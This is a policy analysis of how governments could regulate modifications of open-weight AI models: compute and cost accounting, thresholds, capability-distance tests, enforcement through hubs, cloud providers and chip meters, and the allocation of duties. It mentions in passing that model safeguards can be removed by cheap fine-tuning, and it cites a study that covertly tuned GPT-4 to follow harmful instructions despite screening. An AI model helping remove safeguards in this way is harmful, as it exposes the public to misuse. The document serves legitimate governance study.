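Any rule with a threshold on compute or spending requires someone to add up a total, which depends heavily on what they include. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. They put the final training run at under $450,000 and the whole project, including staff, experiments and outside experts, at about $40 million. A $10 million threshold would apply to this modification if the whole project counted, but not if only the final run did.

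### Money or FLOP?

The cost of even a single run depends on the hourly price used to calculate it. The $450,000 works out to about $5.12 an hour for the run's 87,842 hours on B200 chips. At the B200 rent of $9.52 quoted earlier for late November, the same hours would cost $836,000. A law can specify a standard price, as SB 1047 did with average cloud prices, but the amount of training that a given sum buys still changes whenever rents do.

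FLOP avoids this problem, but no bill lists it. The European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, let developers estimate it in two ways. One is the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

An estimate of the compute used in a modification can depend heavily on the assumed utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. In the first stage of the Thomson run, 128 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second ran for just under 12 days. Chen and colleagues assumed 85% utilisation, which gives 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for that stage, and their total for all stages was 4.6 × 10^23. However, when they measured utilisation on a smaller model, the result for one stage of reinforcement learning was 35%, give or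 take 16.5 percentage points. If they had assumed 30% throughout, the total would have been 2.1 × 10^23, less than half as much. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

Converting between FLOP and money adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and a chip price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning could cost from $210,000 to $1.7 million.

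The formula based on parameters can also give the wrong figure. Qwen3.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its many parts. It uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, and a modifier who put the full number into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23. There is a smaller disagreement about adapters, which save much more memory than arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's derivation puts the remaining arithmetic at about two thirds of the amount needed without adapters, while *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes about 85% for the part of the work that updates the model.

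The Commission counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so switching to a lower-precision format doesn't reduce the FLOP total. Estimates based on chip time have to use the chip's peak speed for the format being used, because a chip performs more operations per second at lower precision.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for money and compute, with duties applying to anyone who exceeds either, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, generating text with a model is cheaper than paying people to write it, but takes a lot of compute where human writing takes none. Two thresholds also guard against mistakes and fraud. If a modifier buys answers from another company's model, nobody outside that company may know how much compute was used, but an invoice will show how much the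 modifier was charged.

### What belongs in the total?

Casper and colleagues would count everything that a developer spends on computing and other technical work for a model, including abandoned versions. (They leave out salaries and the purchase of hardware.) They worry that if some activities are exempt, developers will move their spending into those activities. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for V3, for instance, leaves out the cost of an R1 model whose answers the company used to improve V3. (The published R1 was in turn built on V3.)

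They make two main exceptions. One covers models and data that anyone can download for free, because it is often impossible to find out what these cost and because everyone else can already use them. A regulator might still count anything the same company had released in the previous six months or so, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model just to get the exception. The other exception covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Developers would have to justify this exception in a form that auditors could check, since safety work often makes a model more capable too.

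The Commission makes different choices in several places:

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Commission's guidelines, for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or abandoned runs | Count | Leave out failed experiments |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected examples | Count | Count |
| Published synthetic data | Leave out, unless the developer recently published it | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model | Count, unless the teacher was free to download | Leave out |
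| Training only for safety | Leave out, if the developer can justify it | Count |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Count | Leave out |

These differences can change a total a hundredfold. Chip time for the final s1 run cost about $21. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, the total would also include Gemini's 59,000 answers, at perhaps $885, and the trial run on all of them, at about $1,160, for a total of about $2,070. But the s1 researchers published the examples they chose, so someone else could use them to train an equally capable model and report $21 under either set of rules.

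Preparing data can take a large developer a huge amount of computing. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating and filtering synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer. The Commission would not count the part that went into published data because, it reasons, developers may be unable to tell published synthetic text from other public text.

Because many of these figures must be estimated, Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report listing every estimate and exemption, much like a company's financial accounts. They also want regulators to update the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, as training methods change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain currently rely on the totals that developers report themselves.

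### Text generated during reinforcement learning

Writing practice answers for reinforcement learning takes about two operations per parameter per token, while training on them takes the usual six. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore uses this formula:

FLOP = 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

Suppose a company gives the 70-billion-parameter example model 1,000 problems. The model writes 100 answers to each, at 1,000 tokens per answer, and the company trains it on the best ten answers to each problem. (The Commission uses the same 100-to-10 ratio in an example about synthetic data.) The model generates 100 million tokens and trains on 10 million.

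The training program may also run other models over the answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the original that keeps the tuned model from drifting too far. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* counts a reward model, which scores the answers. If both have 70 billion parameters and process every answer, the total grows like this:

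| What the total includes | FLOP | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the weights | 4.2 × 10^18 | 1 |
| Also generating the answers | 1.8 × 10^19 | 4.3 times |
| Also running the reference model | 3.2 × 10^19 | 7.7 times |
| Also running the reward model | 4.6 × 10^19 | 11 times |

Which row applies in Europe seems to depend on whether the base model poses systemic risk. If it does, the Commission counts all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including rejected answers. For other general-purpose models, it counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which on a natural reading means the first row. The example model is in this second group, so a modifier reaches the one-third limit at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same ratio of generated to kept answers, the modifier could use 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train the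 original model, before the official count reached that limit.

Generation also takes up a far larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a run in which 44 of 60 servers (73%) generated answers and the other 16 did the training. By the formula above, generation would have been only a quarter of the FLOP if the program had trained on every answer. For the smaller of its two reasoning models, *Olmo 3* reports using about 14 times as much GPU capacity to generate answers as to train on them. A company that rejects most of its answers may therefore reach a spending threshold long before it reaches a FLOP threshold.

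### Three firms, 20% each

Many open-weight models are modified by several parties in turn. Suppose three unconnected firms tune the example model one after another, and each adds 20% of the original training compute, or 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP. No firm reaches the European limit of one third, so none becomes a provider. Together, though, they add 60%, which brings the model's total compute to 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold for systemic risk. If the original developer had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission.

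The gap could be even wider if each firm may compare its own training with the model it received, because that model already includes the previous firm's work and the limit therefore rises at every step. Three firms that each added just under a third could then multiply the total by almost 2.4. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines also don't specify whether repeated changes by a single firm are added together.

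Casper and colleagues would treat companies that formally work together as a single developer. This would stop partners from splitting a project to stay below a threshold, but it wouldn't cover the three firms in the example, which don't work together and each got their starting model for free. A regulator could instead require everyone to pass on a running total with the model, but then the duties would fall on whoever crossed the limit. If earlier firms had already added 33.3%, a student might become a provider by adding a few small tuning runs.

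Merging models makes total compute harder to calculate. Developers sometimes average the weights of several models tuned from the same base, which takes almost no computing. Suppose two firms each tune the example model with 10^24 FLOP and a third firm averages the results. The Commission wants the total to include the compute used to train the weights being combined. Counting the shared base model once gives 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk, and counting it twice gives 1.46 × 10^25, above it. Counting it once makes more sense, since the original training happened only once, but the guidelines don't address how to count a shared base.

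A modifier may also not know how much compute went into the base model. Chen and colleagues compared their 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP with the threshold of 10^25 and concluded that the duties for systemic risk did not apply. The one-third test also requires the compute used to train Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, so the modification is below one third of that compute only if Alibaba, its developer, trained it on more than 13.5 trillion tokens. At the lower utilisation of 30%, the dividing line would be about 6.3 trillion tokens. If nobody outside Alibaba could estimate the number, the Commission's fallback limits would apply. The modification is 14 times the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model, but only a seventh of the limit for one with systemic risk.

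### Measuring the change itself

Regulators could avoid much of this accounting by comparing the modified model with the original. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, the Joint Research Centre study by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and co-authors, suggests two ways to do this.

One direct measure compares capability profiles. Testers give both models questions of known difficulty and estimate the level each model reaches in four broad domains of ability. They then add up the differences:

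distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

If a model's levels go from 3, 4, 2 and 3 to 4, 4, 1.5 and 3, the distance is 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other measures of distance because successive changes in the same direction add up. If three firms in turn each raise the same ability by 0.5, the final model is 1.5 away from the original. A regulator can measure this distance by testing only the first and last versions, without records from any of the firms.

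The other measure, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the formula corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always assign 100% probability to the option they choose. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected.

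CAPA uses the probability that a model gives each option, so a less certain model can score low even when compared with itself. For example, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 80% and divides the rest equally among the other three options scores 0 against itself. A regulator would therefore need to know how the original model scores against itself before deciding that a low score means a large change.

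The two measures can give different results. A modified model may answer many questions differently while its overall level stays the same. Another may match the original on every easy question and do much better on the hardest ones, which changes its profile but hardly affects CAPA. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models because profiles reflect broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. CAPA suits a regulator who cares about one field.

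Neither measure is well suited to detecting cheap tampering. A capability profile would barely change if someone removed a model's refusals, and CAPA would detect the change only if the test questions drew out the changed behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) to its profile, but leave the details to future work. They also set no threshold for either measure, because they regard setting one as a policy decision.

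### Do cost and compute predict the change?

Testing every modified model would be a burden, so an easier proxy for the change in behaviour would be useful. Pacchiardi and colleagues list cost, compute and data as proxies for both fine-tuning and distillation, but for quantization they list only its strength, such as the number of bits per weight.

Adding skills or knowledge to a model is also much harder than removing them. The earlier experiments on safeguards partly fit this pattern, since removing refusals took far less training than teaching a model what its developer had filtered out. A single compute threshold would be too high for removals or too low for additions. One training method may also need much less compute than another to make the same change.

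Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that only experiments can show whether a proxy predicts changes in behaviour. For each common method of modification, they propose the following steps:

1. List the quantities that describe the modification, such as compute, the amount of data or the number of bits.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
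4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profile before and after.
5. If one or more of the quantities predict the distance well enough, convert a threshold on distance into a threshold on those quantities.

For quantization, they suggest storing three older models, including GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and testing each version. Using such small models would make the experiment cheap, but the results might not hold for a frontier model.

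The Joint Research Centre released the study in October 2025, three months after the Commission published the one-third test. The Commission's own outside experts still considered the link between the test's proxy and behaviour unproven. Chung and Du's comparison also casts doubt on that link, because their seven models had similar accuracy at very different costs. But those models were all tuned for mathematics, and the teams used different methods. A proper comparison would use one method and vary only the amount of training.

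It would also have to repeat each training run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) warns that tests of one tuned model don't describe the next version, even if the developer retrains it in the same way. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore produce models that behave differently. Repetition need not take much computing, however, since a full audit takes minutes to hours for training procedures like those in the paper.

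Other researchers have looked for a better predictor in the content of the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests a method that examines the data before tuning. In one test on a Qwen model, it predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, and the actual rate after tuning was 63.4%. The method can therefore alert a modifier that something will change, but in this test it greatly underestimated the rate. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings gave no warning. For a smaller Qwen model, the prediction took 449 seconds on one A100, compared with 2,519 seconds for the tuning itself. The method predicts particular behaviours from the content of the data, whereas the experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed would test whether quantities such as cost and compute predict a change in overall ability.

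## Could a rule on modifications be enforced?

Even after deciding how to measure modifications, a regulator would still have to find them. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models, roughly three times as many as at the end of 2024, and many of them are modified versions of other models. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, as quoted by Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that rate.

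These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a derived model. The August figures imply only about 32,000 derivatives of Llama, although an earlier count found over 80,000 at the end of 2024. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put Qwen's derivatives at more than 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged "Qwen". Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026).

### How many would a threshold cover?

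Hugging Face's listings give a model's size and popularity but not the compute used to modify it, so that compute can only be estimated indirectly. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer. A modifier would have to train a 406-million-parameter model on 41 trillion tokens to use 10^23 FLOP, the proposed ceiling on post-training. That is nearly three times the number of tokens used to pretrain the 70-billion-parameter example model. Even a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 620 billion tokens to reach the ceiling.

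Reaching the ceiling would cost about $205,000 in chip time at the speed and rent assumed earlier. If 1% of the Qwen derivatives had reached it, their makers would have spent a total of about $350 million. A few hundred modifications above the ceiling, or around 0.01% of the models on the site, therefore seems a better guess than tens of thousands. The Thomson Reuters model is above the ceiling, and DeepSeek's R1 may be too.

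The largest modifications may still reach many users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 16% of Hugging Face downloads were of models made by continued pretraining, the kind of modification most likely to need a lot of compute. Models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% and quantized models for 4%.

Public listings also leave out models that companies modify privately. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the year's end. Not all of these organisations modified models, but those that did had no reason to publish the results.

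### What each party can see

The original developer can act earliest, because it controls the training data and decides whether to publish the weights. After publication, it can't know what people do with their copies.

Companies that sell fine-tuning are best placed to monitor how others modify models. They know who the customer is, how long the training takes and what the data contains, and they can test the tuned model before the customer uses it. But their screening isn't reliable. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to act on harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. Closer inspection would mean reading data that many customers have good reason to keep private.

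Cloud providers know how large a job is but usually not what it is for. Their billing records already include the type of chip, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that used such signals to tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs. That accuracy would produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's 100,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 4,750 training runs and 4,750 other jobs. A flag also wouldn't show what the training was for.

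Under a less demanding proposal that the study reviews, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. This could work well for thresholds in the millions of dollars. But each provider sees only the computing it sells, so it would miss any that a customer buys elsewhere or runs on its own machines.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face receive the finished model, and they can remove it or restrict who downloads it. Some modifications take no effort to spot. In late October, four of the 30 models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list had names announcing that their restrictions had been removed, and the list showed 1.7 million downloads for one of them. (A name proves little by itself, since uploaders can exaggerate.)

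Hubs could also test the models uploaded to them. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. An hour of automated testing for each new model on a rented H100 would cost about $7,400 a day, which a large company could afford. Human experts could test only a few models. Hubs could choose the most popular ones, because 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of downloads. Choosing by popularity makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, but one download by the wrong group is enough for a biological attack. Hubs also can't test models that are never uploaded to them.

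Modifiers know the purpose, data and cost of their work, so asking them to report is the cheapest way to learn about lawful modifications. Even honest modifiers can make mistakes in their reports, since they may not know how much compute went into the base model or notice that they have weakened its safeguards. People planning harm won't report, but a duty to register would give the authorities grounds to penalise them if the modification were discovered.

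Bertuzzi (2024) predicted in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* that the EU's AI Office would be unable to monitor every fine-tuner, and might instead test samples and rely on scientists to report problems. If 100 of the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face were seriously dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including one. Reports from scientists, hubs and fine-tuning companies would be far more useful for deciding what to test.

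### Three hours or four million

Supervising suppliers of computing power works for pretraining because a large run needs so many chips. The table compares several runs at the speed assumed earlier.

| Run | FLOP | Hours on one H100 | Time on a server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the example model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.9 | 22 minutes |
| Removing safeguards for $60 in the earlier example | 3 × 10^19 | 21 | 2.6 hours |
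| Tuning the example model on 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^20 | 90 | 11 hours |
| Reaching the proposed ceiling on post-training | 10^23 | 69,000 | 1 year |
| Pretraining the example model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 62 years |

Only a large supplier, or a company with its own data centre, can provide 4.4 million GPU-hours in a reasonable time. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this when it asked for reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. Clusters of that size are hard to overlook because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity.

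The first three runs in the table fit on a single server that a university department or small company might own. Smaller models need less hardware. At the rental price Chung and Du used, their $4.71 training run would take about seven hours on one consumer graphics card. If whoever modifies the model owns the card, no cloud provider has a record of the run.

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be fairly easy to enforce, since most of the runs it covers would go through companies that already keep records. A rule on removing safeguards that applied regardless of how much compute was used could not be enforced this way.

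### Tracing a model to its parent

A regulator that finds a dangerous model may need to know which base model it came from, for example to warn the original developer. The model's description may name the base, but the description can be missing or false. Lineage tests look for evidence of the base in the model itself.

Developers start training from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, whereas fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. A simple test treats the weights of two models with the same design as two long lists, a and b, and measures how closely they line up:

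similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of weights in the same position, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared weights. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated lists score close to 0. Two random matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 weights would typically score within about 0.0001 of zero. If fine-tuning changed a matrix by 1% of its size in a random direction, the new version would still score 0.99995 against the original. Real weights don't behave exactly like random numbers, but the gap between these scores is wide enough to allow for that.

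Adapters also leave a clue in the weights. If a modifier merges a rank-16 adapter into the model, subtracting the original weight matrix from the new one gives BA, which is built from only 16 patterns. Ordinary full fine-tuning would rarely produce such a simple difference.

The similarity score is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't tell a parent from its child. It is also high for two models tuned from the same base. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses the problem of telling which model came from which within families of open-weight models. Besides language models, it covers nine families of models that read or generate images, with up to 3.5 billion parameters per model. Each of these families has one base and four fine-tuned descendants, but real family trees can be much bigger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 descendants of one IBM model over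 five generations.

Even a small error rate matters when a regulator searches a whole hub. If a test wrongly linked one unrelated model in a thousand to a given base, comparing that base with all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 3,200 false matches. A match therefore justifies a closer look, but not a penalty.

Enforcing most rules would also take more than knowing a model's lineage. Lineage doesn't show how much compute the modifier used, and comparing weights won't link a distilled model to its teacher if the developer trained the distilled model from scratch. If a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders have to compare answers instead of weights, which gives weaker evidence.

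### Meters on the chips

Some researchers want the chips themselves to record how people use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related mechanisms. Most of the monitoring and inspection methods that regulators could use today work from outside the chip, using sources such as cloud records, electricity meters and visits to data centres.

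A tamper-resistant counter of operations inside the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If work started in January 2027, such counters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed its counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

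Another approach uses a protected area of the chip that can prove which program ran there. A modifier could use it to show that a job stayed below a compute limit, or left out a prohibited dataset, without handing over the data. Current versions on GPUs can't cover a job that uses several GPUs, so they can't be used to check a frontier training run. They might work better for a QLoRA job on one GPU, but Ansari rates this use, too, as needing more research. It would mainly help honest firms prove that they had followed the rules.

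Even a perfect meter that counted every operation couldn't show what the operations were for. Ansari cites research which found that limits low enough to block attacks that use very small models would also disrupt many legitimate academic and business projects.

Regulators could also try to control how people use a modified model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for doing this and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology in use. Fine-tuning can remove any controls inside the model, but checks that a platform runs separately, such as identity checks on customers, can remain in place. Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage, and finds no mechanism adequate against a technically advanced state running the model itself. The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms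 and agreed exactly on five.

### Who should have the duties?

A government can place duties on original developers, place them on modifiers, or impose no new duties and rely on guidance and the courts. Williams and colleagues compare these approaches and point out that a government can combine them.

Original developers are few and well funded, and many already restrict or monitor how customers modify their models. A law could require them to test what modifications might do, check customers' identities, or refuse fine-tuning above, say, 10% of the original training compute unless they carry out extra checks. Many of these duties are impractical for open-weight models. The regulator would also have no direct power over a modifier who got past the developer's precautions, and a developer worried about penalties might forbid useful modifications or keep customers under close surveillance.

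One duty that Williams and colleagues list is for the original developer to add a "buffer" to its safety assessment, to allow for likely modifications, and to state how far the buffer extends. This would help modifiers as well, because those who stayed within the buffer could rely on the developer's assessment instead of repeating it. A small firm tuning the model on ten million tokens of tax advice would then have little to do beyond recording the change. This could work even for open-weight models, because the developer does the testing before release.

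Rules for modifiers would let a regulator act against the person who made a dangerous change, and well-meaning firms would know what the law requires of them. But regulators would have to supervise thousands of people and companies, not just a small number of developers. There may not be enough specialists to write and review so many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A customer who tunes a model through an API may also lack the access to find or repair a weakened safeguard.

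Tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, could avoid the need to write rules in advance because it already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. It can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, and firms pay only if harm occurs. However, the injured person has to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, usually with little information about the model. Lawmakers could make this easier by presuming that the developer was responsible. Liability also has little effect on people who can't pay, such as someone who removes a model's safeguards for $60 and could never compensate the victims of a large attack.

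Voluntary guidance is quicker to introduce than a binding rule and lets a government test duties before making them compulsory. Courts might also use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. But it is likely to have the most influence on careful companies, which are not the main worry.

For closed models, it makes sense to leave duties on modifiers until last, as Williams and colleagues prefer, because the company that sells fine-tuning can observe each job and stop it. For open-weight models, duties on the developer can prevent harm only if they apply before the developer publishes the weights.

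### The cost to small firms and researchers

Compliance costs often burden small companies most, because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the project. Williams and colleagues warn that high costs could drive small modifiers out of the market or lead them to ignore the law, but don't estimate those costs. If the paperwork and tests cost $20,000, that would be about 10% of the chip cost of a modification that used 10^23 FLOP, and over 2,300 times the chip cost of the $8.60 job.

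CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) has a similar concern about Europe's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants. If the law treats minor changes of use as significant, many companies that merely use a general-purpose system could take on a provider's duties. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes this paper or contributed to it, though CERRE says that they bear no responsibility for its content.)

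The usual reply, that a high threshold spares nearly everyone, holds for thresholds like 10^23 FLOP, which few small firms or university laboratories could afford to reach. But a rule that also covered cheap removal of safeguards would apply to researchers who test safeguards by trying to break them, as Hossain and colleagues did. Without an easy-to-use research exemption, such a rule would discourage work that reveals how weak the safeguards are.

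### After publication, and across borders

Once a developer has published a model's weights, enforcement can slow the spread of dangerous versions but can't undo the release. A model hub can delete a modified version, a cloud company can refuse to run it, and a court can penalise a business that sells access to it. These measures make the version harder to find and harder to use on a large scale.

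Many of the most important base models also come from abroad. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones. An American law that put duties only on original developers would be hard to enforce against the Chinese laboratories that made those base models. A law on modifiers would apply to the American companies, but not to someone in a third country who modified the same weights and put them online.

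Governments could try to ban the most capable open-weight models. The newsletter Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that if the United States banned open models above a compute threshold, another country would eventually train and release similar models, which would enter the American market with less oversight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

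The argument is strong against a permanent ban by one country but weaker against delaying a particular release, because a delay can be useful even if another country's developers catch up. Its usefulness depends on how soon they do. According to Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网, the leading open models match the best closed ones on some benchmarks after two to five months, and Mozilla's own estimate is about 4.4 months. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a government that finds one in a closed model has only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability and modify it at home.
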